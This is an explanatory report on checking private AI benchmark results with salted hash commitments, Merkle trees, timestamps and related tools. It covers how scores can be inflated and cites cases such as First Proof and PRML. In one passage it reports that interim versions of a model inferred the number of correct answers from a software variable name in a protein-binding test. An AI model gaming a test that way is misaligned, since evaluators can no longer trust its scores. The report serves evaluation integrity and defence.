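# Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for private AI benchmark results

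## What is a private benchmark result, and why is it hard to check?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. A benchmark result is private when outsiders cannot see the tasks, cannot obtain the model, or both. Some of the most consequential results are private, because AI companies now use their own engineering problems to test how well their models do AI research, and they consider the scores when deciding how dangerous a model is. Cryptographers have long had ways to check statements about secret data, and researchers have recently begun to apply two of them, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, to the outputs and scores of AI models.

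A hypothetical company has collected 200 tasks, each a problem that one of its engineers once solved at work. It runs its newest model on them and reports that the model passed 124, or 62%. It publishes neither the tasks nor the model, so outsiders have only the company's word for the result.

### What the number depends on

The 62% depends on six things. The weights are the numbers set during training; with the architecture, they determine what the model computes. The task set is the 200 items and any code, data files or other material needed to run them. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides prompts, tools, memory and a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The grader is the program or procedure that decides whether an answer passes. The last two are the number of attempts at each task and the scoring rule that converts the grader's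 results into a percentage. Let S(W, t) be the answer that scaffold S produces with weights W on task t, and let the grader G return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With one attempt per task, the score is the sum of G(t, S(W, t)) over all 200 tasks, divided by 200.

The company could skip all of this and make the number up. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts from the possibility that a dishonest provider could fake the individual outputs or just the total. But a score can easily mislead even when every run took place, as developers' own reports and corrections show.

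A company usually has several models at once, and the weights it tested may not be the weights its customers get. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), lists scores that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026 for a test of how close its models come to substituting for its researchers. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%, and an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%. Anthropic labelled the two correctly, but if it had printed the higher score beside the released model's name, readers could not have detected the swap from the score alone. A single score can also include answers from two models. When the testing firm Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it let an older model retry the questions that Fable 5 refused. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18%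 with those retries and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

A simpler way to inflate the score is to change the task set. If the company quietly drops 40 tasks that its model failed, 124 of 200 becomes 124 of 160, or 77.5%. It could also have trained the model on the tasks beforehand. Honest test-makers get task sets wrong too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with that model, says that some problems in an older internal test were unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. In another test, on protein binding, some interim versions of the model used the name of a software variable to infer how many right answers each question had.

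The scaffold can distort a score in either direction. For its hardest security tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access, the highest effort setting and up to 64 subordinate agents, and the model needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser. The same model would score far lower with one prompt and ten minutes. A developer may have reason to understate a model's score on AI research, because a high score can count as evidence that the model is dangerous and needs costly safeguards. Developers also make mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the runs.

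A lenient grader passes answers that an engineer would reject. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked correctly but wasn't usable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A grader that only runs tests would pass this code. The published description of a grader can also differ from the grader actually used. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card of Claude Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that was not yet in place for the published runs.

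Allowing extra attempts raises a score the most for the least effort. Suppose the model has a 21.5% chance of passing any task on one attempt, so that it would pass about 43 of the 200. If it gets four independent attempts at each task and needs only one success, its chance of passing a task rises to 1 − 0.785⁴, or about 62%, and it would pass about 124. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the gain smaller, but it can still be large. According to OpenAI, the security firm Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long attack exercises at least once, while its average success rate was 59%. Both figures are true, so a reader who sees only one needs to know whether it counts exercises solved at least once or averages over all attempts.

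The scoring rule can change a result by just as much. On a set of 156 questions about failed laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. The invented company's "124 of 200" includes the denominator, which a bare percentage omits, but it doesn't show what the company counted as a pass.

### Why the tasks and the weights stay secret

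The obvious remedy is to publish everything. Companies have three reasons not to, and none of them is merely an excuse.

Publishing tasks taken from a company's own engineering would expose its code and plans. A realistic debugging problem needs the codebase where the bug occurred, the logs of the failed experiment and often the discussion around it, and a competitor could learn from these what the company was trying to build. Some tasks are also unsafe to publish. OpenAI withholds the names of the software in one of its security tests because all but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown, and the software's maintainers still have to fix them.

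Published tests also lose their value because their questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recall that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems from the site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which was an early sign of this problem. The research group Epoch AI similarly warns that models have probably seen the open-source programs they must rebuild in its own MirrorCode test. Even an unpublished task can leak, because anyone who tests a model over the internet sends the full text of each task to the servers of the company that runs the model.

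Companies protect a model's weights because anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying and can remove its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, encrypts Astra's stored weights and restricts access to them even among its own staff.

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method of adding up the score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They argue for private content and public design, on the model of the American SAT exam, whose publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and validity studies. The invented company could follow this advice with little downside. Outsiders could then judge whether its 200 tasks sound like a sensible test, but they still couldn't tell whether the model passed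 124 of them.

### What one company disclosed

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes a real example similar to the invented case. The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks where the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had found in real experiments, without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement on its previous model, but still below its indicative threshold for "High" capability, a level in the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

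The written account omits the bugs, the grader, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the threshold. A score of 78.05% is what 32 passes out of 41 would give, so each bug counts for about 2.4 percentage points. If the score was close to the threshold, a few disputed verdicts could decide which side it fell on. In the same document, OpenAI gives much more detail about PostTrainBench Lite, which uses public models and public benchmarks. It lists the hardware, the five-hour limit, the twelve combinations of model and task and the exact scoring formula, so an outsider could come close to repeating the test.

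Anthropic runs a similar evaluation, CoBench, and explains more of its method in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to diagnose a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the diagnosis against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic says a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%. However, it keeps the problems private, and their number grew slightly between the August and September reports. Anthropic warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. It does not think the new problems changed the scores much, but nobody outside the company can check this.

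Private results do get some checking. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal AI research evaluations. METR saw some of that evidence under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic allowed the review to appear without redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Before the September release, METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents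 and code and asked it whether the draft of the August report omitted or misrepresented anything. Because the model is Anthropic's own, its answer is unlikely to reassure a reader who doubts the company.

### Who holds the secrets

How hard a score is to check depends on which party holds the tasks and which holds the model.

Sometimes the tasks are public and only the weights are secret. Anyone can then read the tasks and judge whether the grader is fair, and if the developer sells access to the model, anyone who can pay for it can rerun the test. Outsiders can't rerun it when the model has no public access, as with software that screens job applicants or that a government uses internally. South and colleagues write that outsiders must then take the developer's results "at face value". They propose a cryptographic proof that one fixed set of secret weights produced the stated answers to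 the public questions.

In other cases an outside evaluator holds the tasks and the developer holds the model. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that the vendors never see, and Scale AI ranks language models on undisclosed questions. It helps that the developer no longer reports its own score, but Truong and colleagues warn that a private evaluator that also sells advice to developers has reasons to please them. The evaluator also usually has to send its tasks to the developer's machines and trust that the model answering is the one the developer named. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes work by the nonprofit OpenMined on arrangements in which the evaluator doesn't reveal its tasks and the developer doesn't reveal its model.

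A result is hardest to check when the developer holds both the tasks and the model, as the invented company does, and as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their internal tests. Outsiders have neither, so they cannot run the test themselves. They also cannot rely on an independent evaluator's reputation, because the developer chose the tasks, built the scaffold, wrote the grader and calculated the score. Any evidence that the 62% is genuine has to come from the company, in a form it could not have produced if the claim were false.

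### Four basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the same file can compute the same fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that has the same fingerprint. The company could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them.

A commitment is a published value that binds the company to secret data without revealing it. If the company commits to its 200 tasks today and reveals them next year, outsiders can check that the tasks haven't changed.

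A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. In principle, the company could prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash passed 124 of the 200 committed tasks, while keeping both the weights and the tasks secret.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running in the enclave. An outsider can use the attestation to check that an agreed test program ran on the company's computers, but has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they protect its signing keys.

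## What do a published hash and a timestamp prove about a secret task set?

The hypothetical company can commit to its 200 tasks in a few minutes with free software and have a third party record the date. An auditor who later sees the tasks can check that they are the ones the company had on that date. The auditor still has to judge whether the tasks are any good, and needs other evidence that the model attempted them.

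### Making and opening a commitment

The company first has to put its files in a fixed format, because a hash depends on every byte. One extra space at the end of a line gives a different hash. This can cause trouble even with a very small file, such as a PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), which records what a test has to achieve before anyone runs it. The developer C. Öztürk proposed PRML in 2026 and wrote software for it in four programming languages. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* reports that the number 0.000001 came out as 1.0e-06 in Python, 0.000001 in Rust and 1e-6 in JavaScript. All three are correct, but their hashes differ. Öztürk had to add exact rules for writing numbers and sorting the fields.

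A task set made of code, logs and messages is much harder to hash correctly. Programs that pack files into an archive usually store the time when each file last changed, so packing the same 200 tasks twice can produce two archives with different hashes. The company can keep the exact archive it hashed, or hash each file separately and then hash a sorted list of the file names and their hashes. It also has to include everything a task needs. If a task downloads a software library when it runs, the hash doesn't cover the library, and a later update to the library could make the task easier or impossible.

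Next the company generates a salt, such as 32 random bytes, puts it in front of the packed files and hashes the two together. It can use SHA-256, a common hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If m is the packed task set, r the salt and H the hash function, the commitment is c = H(r, m). The company publishes c and keeps r and m secret. To open the commitment, it gives r and m to an auditor, who computes H(r, m) and compares the result with c.

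A commitment should be binding and hiding. Binding means the company can't open c with any data except what it committed to. Hiding means c reveals nothing about the data. Cryptography notes from Stanford compare a commitment to a locked, opaque box that Alice gives to Bob. Bob can't see the contents until Alice sends him the key, and Alice can't change them once Bob has the box. But she can send a key that doesn't fit. Similarly, the company can refuse to open its commitment, and outsiders can't use the hash to force it to.

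Binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. A cheating company would look for such a pair, say a respectable task set and an easy one, before publishing anything. Because it could vary both inputs, it would need far fewer attempts than someone trying to match a hash already fixed. For SHA-256 it would still need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, according to the tutorial *Commitment schemes*. A machine that tried 10²¹ inputs a second would take about 11 billion years.

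### Why a hash needs a salt

Suppose one of the company's tasks asks which of 1,000 recent code changes made a training run fail, so the answer is a number from 1 to 1,000. If the company publishes the plain hash of that answer, an outsider with a laptop can hash all 1,000 numbers and find the match in well under a second. This doesn't require breaking SHA-256 or running it backwards. Another set of notes from Stanford rejects the plain hash as a commitment because the message may have too little entropy, meaning it may be too easy to guess.

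With a secret 32-byte salt, the outsider would have to guess the salt and the answer together, from 1,000 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. According to lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a hash commitment is binding with or without a salt if the hash function resists collisions, but only the salted version hides a guessable message.

A competitor with a leaked copy of even a long engineering task could hash it and compare the result with the published hash to learn whether the company uses it as a test. A secret salt prevents this. Each task should have its own salt, because if all 200 tasks shared one, opening a single task would reveal the salt and let others test guesses at the short answers to the other 199.

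The usual proof that H(r, m) hides m has a small theoretical gap because it treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. The Stanford notes describe this model as controversial but add that practical cryptography relies on it everywhere. A badly generated salt is much more likely to cause trouble for the invented company.

### Opening one task and keeping the others secret

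To check a single hash of the whole task set, the auditor needs all 200 tasks. The company can avoid this with a Merkle tree. With four tasks t1 to t4 and four salts r1 to r4, it computes seven hashes:

```
L1 = H(r1, t1)   L2 = H(r2, t2)   L3 = H(r3, t3)   L4 = H(r4, t4)
P  = H(L1, L2)                    Q  = H(L3, L4)
R  = H(P, Q)
```

The company publishes only R, the root of the tree. To open task 3, it gives the auditor t3, r3, L4 and P. The auditor hashes r3 and t3 to get L3, hashes L3 and L4 to get Q, then hashes P and Q and checks that the result is R. Changing even one character of task 3 would change L3, Q and the root. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other tasks, because L4 and P come from salted data.

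The amount of data needed to open one task grows slowly with the number of tasks. A tree over 200 tasks has eight levels of hashing above the tasks' own hashes, since eight levels can cover up to 2⁸, or 256, tasks. The company can therefore open any task by giving the task, its salt and at most eight other hashes, which take up no more than 256 bytes in total. Careful programmers also put one marker byte before each task and a different one before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a task.

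The company should publish the number of tasks along with the root. Otherwise it could build a tree over 240 tasks, open the 200 that suit it and never mention the other 40. Öztürk plans to add a field for the total number of entries in the next version of PRML, to make this kind of selective disclosure harder.

### What else the company has to commit to

If the company commits only to its tasks, it can still change everything else that affects the result. Suppose its safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more, and its model scores 62%. The company could raise the threshold to 65% and write its report as though it had always been 65%. Outsiders can't rule this out for real tests when the developer doesn't publish the threshold, as with OpenAI's internal debugging test.

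PRML addresses this problem. A PRML file has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier, the creation time, the metric, a comparison sign, the threshold, the dataset's name and hash, the random seed, and the claimant's name. Öztürk's program falsify puts these into a fixed format and hashes them with SHA-256. In one example, a model must reach an accuracy of at least 0.85, and the file's hash begins 9cb2a71b. If somebody lowers the threshold to 0.80, the hash begins 77559d46 instead, and the program reports tampering, even though the model's accuracy of 0.934 passes both thresholds.

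The nine fields cover some parts of a test well and leave out others.

| Part of the test | What the nine fields hold | What the company could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Name and hash | Nothing, if the hash covers every file the tasks need |
| Metric | Name | The calculation behind the name, such as how it treats refusals |
| Threshold | Number and comparison sign | Nothing |
| Seed, the starting point for random choices | Number | Whether the software really uses it |
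| Weights | Nothing | Which model takes the test |
| Scaffold | Nothing | Prompts, tools, and limits on time and tokens |
| Grader | Nothing | The rules that decide what passes |
| Attempts | Nothing | One attempt at each task, or the best of four |

The last row alone could raise the number of tasks a model passes from about 43 to 124. PRML also has an optional field for code, which could help with the scaffold and the grader. An add-on for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, adds the model version, the number of samples and the task name. But in the example in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, the model version is a product name with a date, so a checker has to trust that the name always refers to the same weights.

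The invented company would do better to write one longer file containing the Merkle root of the tasks, the number of tasks (200), hashes of the weights, scaffold and grader, the number of attempts, the seed, the scoring formula and the threshold. The file should also include rules for cases such as refusals, crashes and timeouts. The company would then hash the file with a salt, because most of its contents are easy to guess.

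Some of these things can't be usefully hashed. If the grader is a language model that another company runs on its servers, the invented company can record the model's name and instructions, but it can't stop the owner from updating the model. With human graders, it can commit to the written instructions and, after grading, to each verdict, but it can't commit in advance to how strictly a person will read an answer.

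A commitment can also be to an empty file. The sample PRML file in Öztürk's article gives a dataset hash that begins e3b0c442, which is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is a harmless placeholder that people who work with hashes may recognise. But if the invented company added a salt to an empty file before hashing it, nobody could tell the resulting commitment from a commitment to 200 difficult tasks. Until the company opens at least part of the commitment or proves something about the data, the hash isn't evidence that the tasks exist.

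PRML is small and new. In the funding request *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, Öztürk says that one person wrote the specification and all four versions of the software, and asks for about $6,000 to pay an outside reviewer to try to break them. The reviewer would check, among other things, whether a secret commitment is binding, meaning that it can't be opened as two different sets of criteria. SHA-256 doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a flaw in the fixed format could let two different files produce the same bytes.

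Few people use the format so far. In May 2026 Öztürk publicly set a target of three outside contributors within two weeks and got none. One completed example is an evaluation of a watermark for AI-written text. Öztürk fixed and timestamped its pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run. Eight of the twelve outcomes met their marks, and the published results include the four that didn't. Most evaluators don't record their criteria in any checkable form. The documentation for falsify describes 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their thresholds, and a reader can work out what counted as a good result in only three of them.

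### Publishing the questions and hashing the answers

Evaluators have a different problem when the questions are safe to publish but the answers are dangerous. The answer key to a test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, would serve as a handbook. Bricman (2023) proposes in *Hashmarks* that evaluators publish the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. A developer puts a question to a model, hashes its answer and checks whether the hash matches the published one. Websites check passwords in much the same way, without storing the passwords themselves.

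To create the answer key, several experts each write questions and hash the answers. An auditor sends every expert the others' questions, and the experts return hashes of their own answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. This lets the auditor remove doubtful questions without reading any answers.

A hashmark can't have a secret salt because everyone needs to be able to check answers, which also lets anyone check guesses. Bricman uses the text of the question as a public salt. This prevents an attacker from reusing one table of hashed answers across questions, but it doesn't stop them from guessing the answer to an individual question. Bricman uses argon2id to slow down guessing, since it is a hash function designed to be slow and use a lot of memory. With the paper's settings, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash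 a minute.

At that speed, an attacker can find a yes-or-no answer in two minutes. Trying 1,000 possible answers takes about 17 hours on one core, or one minute on 1,000 rented cores. Trying a million takes nearly two years on one core, or 17 hours on 1,000. If a core rents for five cents an hour, the shorter list costs about 80 cents to try and the longer one $830. Slow hashing might deter a curious person, but it wouldn't deter a well-funded group that wanted the name of one chemical and had a list of a million candidates.

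Language models make guessing even easier, because an attacker can ask one to rank the candidates and try the most likely first. If the right answer is among the top 100, the search takes at most 100 minutes on one core. Bricman admits that the slow hash and the public salt are the only defences against this, but replies that a model which ranks the answer so highly already has part of the knowledge. That is a fair point about what the test measures, but an attacker who uses the hashmark to confirm the model's guess still learns something new. The protection also weakens over time, because better models produce shorter lists of candidates and nobody can withdraw a published hash.

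Bricman also considers telling developers only how many answers were right. An attacker could still test a particular answer by changing it and submitting the set again. If the total drops by one, the old answer was correct.

Hashmarks need answers that can be written in only one way. "Aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" name the same drug but have unrelated hashes, so a model could know the answer and fail. The method suits a question that asks for a chemical formula in a standard notation, but not the invented company's tasks, which ask for working code or a diagnosis and whose questions are also secret. Bricman acknowledges that the method also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score.

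### Proving the date

A date in the file doesn't prove when the hypothetical company made its commitment, since the company could write any date. Posting the hash on its own website doesn't help much either, because it could edit the page.

An AI company might also show different hashes to different people. Todd's *Commitments and single use seals* describes a bitcoin exchange that wants to hide a theft. It holds only 49 bitcoins and sends each customer a list of accounts that adds up to 49. Alice's list shows her correct balance of 10 but understates Wendy's as 18. Wendy's list shows her correct balance of 33 but understates Alice's as 3. Each customer checks her own balance and finds it correct. The exchange couldn't do this if it had publicly committed to one list. An AI company could similarly give one hash to a regulator and another to a journalist, so it needs to publish its commitment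 where everyone sees the same thing.

One way for the company to date its hash is to get a signed token under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The company sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the tasks. An auditor later checks the signature against the authority's public key and confirms that the token contains the company's published hash. The auditor has to trust that the authority kept an accurate clock, guarded its signing key and did not backdate tokens. The company can reduce this dependence by collecting tokens from several unrelated authorities, because a false date would then require all of them to fail.

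A public append-only log requires less trust in a single organisation. Its operator adds each entry to a Merkle tree and regularly signs a checkpoint containing the tree's current size and root. The company keeps a short proof that its hash is in the tree. Anyone who saved an earlier checkpoint can ask the operator for a proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one, so the operator can't change old entries unnoticed. The operator could still show one version of the log to the company and another to everyone else, which outsiders can detect only by comparing checkpoints. The log itself shows only the order of its entries. To date an entry, a checker relies on the operator's clock, a separate signed token or someone's dated copy of a checkpoint.

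The falsify program can get both kinds of evidence. It requests an RFC 3161 token and adds an entry to Rekor, a public log where software developers record signatures. One of its sample receipts shows that a PRML file existed by 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026 and gives its log entry number as 76,716,892. Proving that an entry is in a log of that size takes only about 27 hashes. A company that wants to keep the file private can use an option that publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

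The company can also put its hash in a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep copies of. Under *CIP 0190*, a technical proposal for the Cardano blockchain, a transaction carries one or more hashes, and the time of its block is the evidence that the data existed by then. The proposal is meant to let anyone check this from public records, without help from the company or a timestamping authority. The auditor instead trusts that nobody can gain enough control over the chain to rewrite an old block. Recording a hash costs a transaction fee, but many people can share one fee by combining their hashes in a Merkle tree and recording only the root.

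None of these methods shows when the test was run. The company could run its model in February, see which tasks it fails, delete them and commit to the rest in March. The token, the log entry and the block would all be genuine. IETF's *Proof of Process* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, makes a similar point about documents in general, that an RFC 3161 timestamp proves a document existed but not how it was produced. The evidence is stronger if the company commits long before it could have run the test. If it committed to its tasks a year before it finished training the model, it can't have used that model's results to pick them, although it could have used an older model as a guide. It could also make several commitments and open only the one that turned out well.

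### Why a new timestamp doesn't mean new tasks

A timestamp proves that the data existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier it was created. A company can timestamp a three-year-old file today. This matters because a model may have trained on old tasks.

The company can show that a file is recent by including something nobody could have known earlier. Several organisations publish random numbers at regular intervals, and a file that contains the number published at noon can't be older than noon. If the company timestamps that file at one o'clock, it must have finished the file within that hour. But this dates only the finished file, because the company could have added the number to 200 tasks it had stored for three years.

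The company can show that the tasks themselves are new only if the random number determines their content. Suppose it commits to a program that generates logic puzzles, waits for the next public random number and feeds that number into the program. Nobody could have trained a model on those exact puzzles beforehand, although they could have trained it on thousands of similar ones. This doesn't work for problems taken from real engineering, because the random number can't determine their content. The evidence of when an engineer fixed each bug is in the company's own records.

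The same method can help date the run. The company commits to the tasks and the rest of the test, waits for a public random number and uses it as the seed for the model's random choices. It then timestamps the model's answers. If the answers depend on the seed, the run must have taken place between the number's publication and the timestamp. A cheating company could copy the new number into the records of an old run, so an auditor would have to rerun some tasks with the same weights and seed and check whether the answers match. This check can be difficult because large models don't always give identical answers on different hardware, even with the same seed. nocherry's draft *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification* also uses a number published after the commitment, but to decide which of the committed items the company must open.

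### How long the evidence lasts

A company may keep its tasks secret for years, so somebody may have to check the commitment long after the test. The most ordinary danger is bad record-keeping, because the company must keep the exact files and every salt. If it loses a salt, it can never open that part of the commitment, and outsiders can't tell whether it really lost the salt.

The hash function might also weaken after the company uses it, as MD5 did when researchers published collisions for it in 2004. The old commitment would usually still be good, because to cheat, the company needed two task sets with the same hash before it published that hash. Afterwards, it would have to find a second task set that matches a fixed hash. For a sound 256-bit function, that takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, compared with 2¹²⁸ to find any two task sets with the same hash. The exception is a company that already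 knew how to make collisions when it committed.

Signed timestamps are more fragile. An RFC 3161 token depends on the authority's signature, so anyone who learns to forge that type of signature can make a token with any date. Nobody could then tell the company's real 2026 token from a forgery made ten years later. The signatures on a log's checkpoints and on the blocks of chains such as Cardano have the same weakness. Logs and blockchains have some protection because many people hold old copies that a forger can't change, such as a checkpoint that a university archived in 2026.

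This question became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use but declined to name the algorithms.

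Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only make them somewhat less secure, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures on existing timestamps are at risk. The announcement also gives them no reason to trust SHA-256 more or less than before.

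The episode does show that an AI company with a powerful unreleased model could know about a weakness in a hash or signature scheme before the people who check its commitments do. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret, for good reasons. An auditor who accepts the phrase "practically impossible" is therefore relying only on what is publicly known.

The usual remedy is to renew a timestamp before the old signature scheme fails. The company hashes its original data together with the old token and has an authority sign the result with a newer scheme. A future auditor can then check that the old token existed when nobody could forge it. If the company waits until forgeries are possible, the renewal can't prove the original date.

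Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes from the week's events that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, not by their faith in any one algorithm. PRML's first version does poorly by that standard because it allows only SHA-256, and using anything else would require a new version. The invented company can publish a SHA-256 hash of its salted file together with a second hash from a function with a different design, such as SHA3-256. To cheat, it would then have to find one pair of files that collides under both functions. It can also get one timestamp token with a conventional signature and another with a post-quantum signature, if it can find an authority that offers one, and put the same hashes in a public log.

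## What does revealing the tasks later add, and what if they cannot be revealed?

Until the hypothetical company opens its commitment, outsiders know only that it had some data by a certain date. If it published the 200 tasks and their salts, anyone could examine the 62% result in detail, but the company would need new tasks for its next model. If the tasks can never be public, the company can still show an auditor a random sample in confidence.

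### What outsiders can do with the tasks

Once outsiders have checked the tasks against the published Merkle root, they can read them and look for faults. Suppose they find that the log files in 12 tasks contain the answer, and the model passed all 12. Without those tasks its score is 112 of 188, or 59.6%. If the company's policy requires extra safeguards at 60%, as in the earlier example, the model needs them only if the 12 faulty tasks are counted. Corrections like this can also separate models that looked equal. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equally many errors on GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems, but that Llama made eight times as many as Claude after researchers corrected the set.

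If the company committed to the model's answers when the test ended, it can publish those too. Outsiders can then rerun the grader and count the passes. This would expose a miscount, or a grader that differs from its published description, but it wouldn't show which model wrote the answers. Outsiders can also test other models on the tasks. If a model that anyone can download passes 120 of them with the same scaffold, the company's result of 124 isn't a sign of unusual ability.

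Once the invented company reveals its tasks, it can't reliably use the test again, because later models may train on them. To show how much this can matter, Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8k, and the accuracy of some Phi and Mistral models fell by up to 13%. The company could replace its tasks only as fast as its engineers solved new problems worth testing. To compare a new model with an old one, it would have to run both on the new tasks.

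### First Proof's encrypted answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried a simple form of delayed reveal. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten research questions, and the group posted encrypted answers. Each question had come up in one author's own research, and that author had a proof of roughly five pages or less that the group believed had never appeared online. The group encrypted the answers on 5 February and released them on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

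Unlike a hash, an encrypted file contains the data itself, so people who have downloaded it need only the key to read it. But it can be a weaker commitment than a hash, because some common encryption methods allow a cheat to prepare one file that decrypts to two different documents under two different keys. Careful organisers would therefore also publish a salted hash of the unencrypted answers.

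Before choosing the ten questions, the group tried about 20 on leading models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer the authors hadn't known about. This check could itself have leaked the questions. The group turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the questions for three days and OpenAI for 30.

The release let everyone compare the AI systems' proofs with proofs the authors had fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company first thought its answer to question 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind because of the official commentary and other people's analysis. That left five answers it thought had a high chance of being correct.

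The commentary also exposed weaknesses in the test. In the group's own trials, public models had correctly answered only questions 9 and 10. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof already existed for question 9, and that a sketch of a proof for question 1 had been on its author's website. For question 10, the model's method was faster than the author's, but Abouzaid and colleagues found its main idea in an earlier paper. Both correct answers therefore had close precedents, which readers could not have learned from the score of two out of ten alone.

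Experts didn't agree on a final score for the AI companies even with the answers public. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, counts five apparently correct answers from OpenAI and about six from Google DeepMind, and says the two companies together at least partly solved as many as eight problems. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences puts the combined total at six or more and adds that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

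Public models solved only three problems, even after outsiders built elaborate scaffolds for them. As Howlett notes, the companies may have had better unreleased models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said that nobody had intervened. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry and, for some problems, had picked the best of several attempts. Nobody could tell from the encrypted answers how much this help mattered, because they recorded only what the mathematicians knew.

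The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) kept ten new problems secret until after the test and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. The organisers ran each system on servers they controlled, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each problem's author had recorded in advance how difficult and original the proof was, which made it harder to dismiss a problem as easy once a machine had solved it. On 10 June the organisers published the problems, human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs, the logs and the code.

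A third round followed in October, and First Proof (2026) again published the full record. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from an academic team, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven. Another team then ran its own system, Ansatz, offline on the published problems, without giving it the official descriptions of the solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that a second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. This score is therefore weaker evidence than the referees' scores.

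Each round uses up its questions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year.

### A sealed exam with a compulsory release

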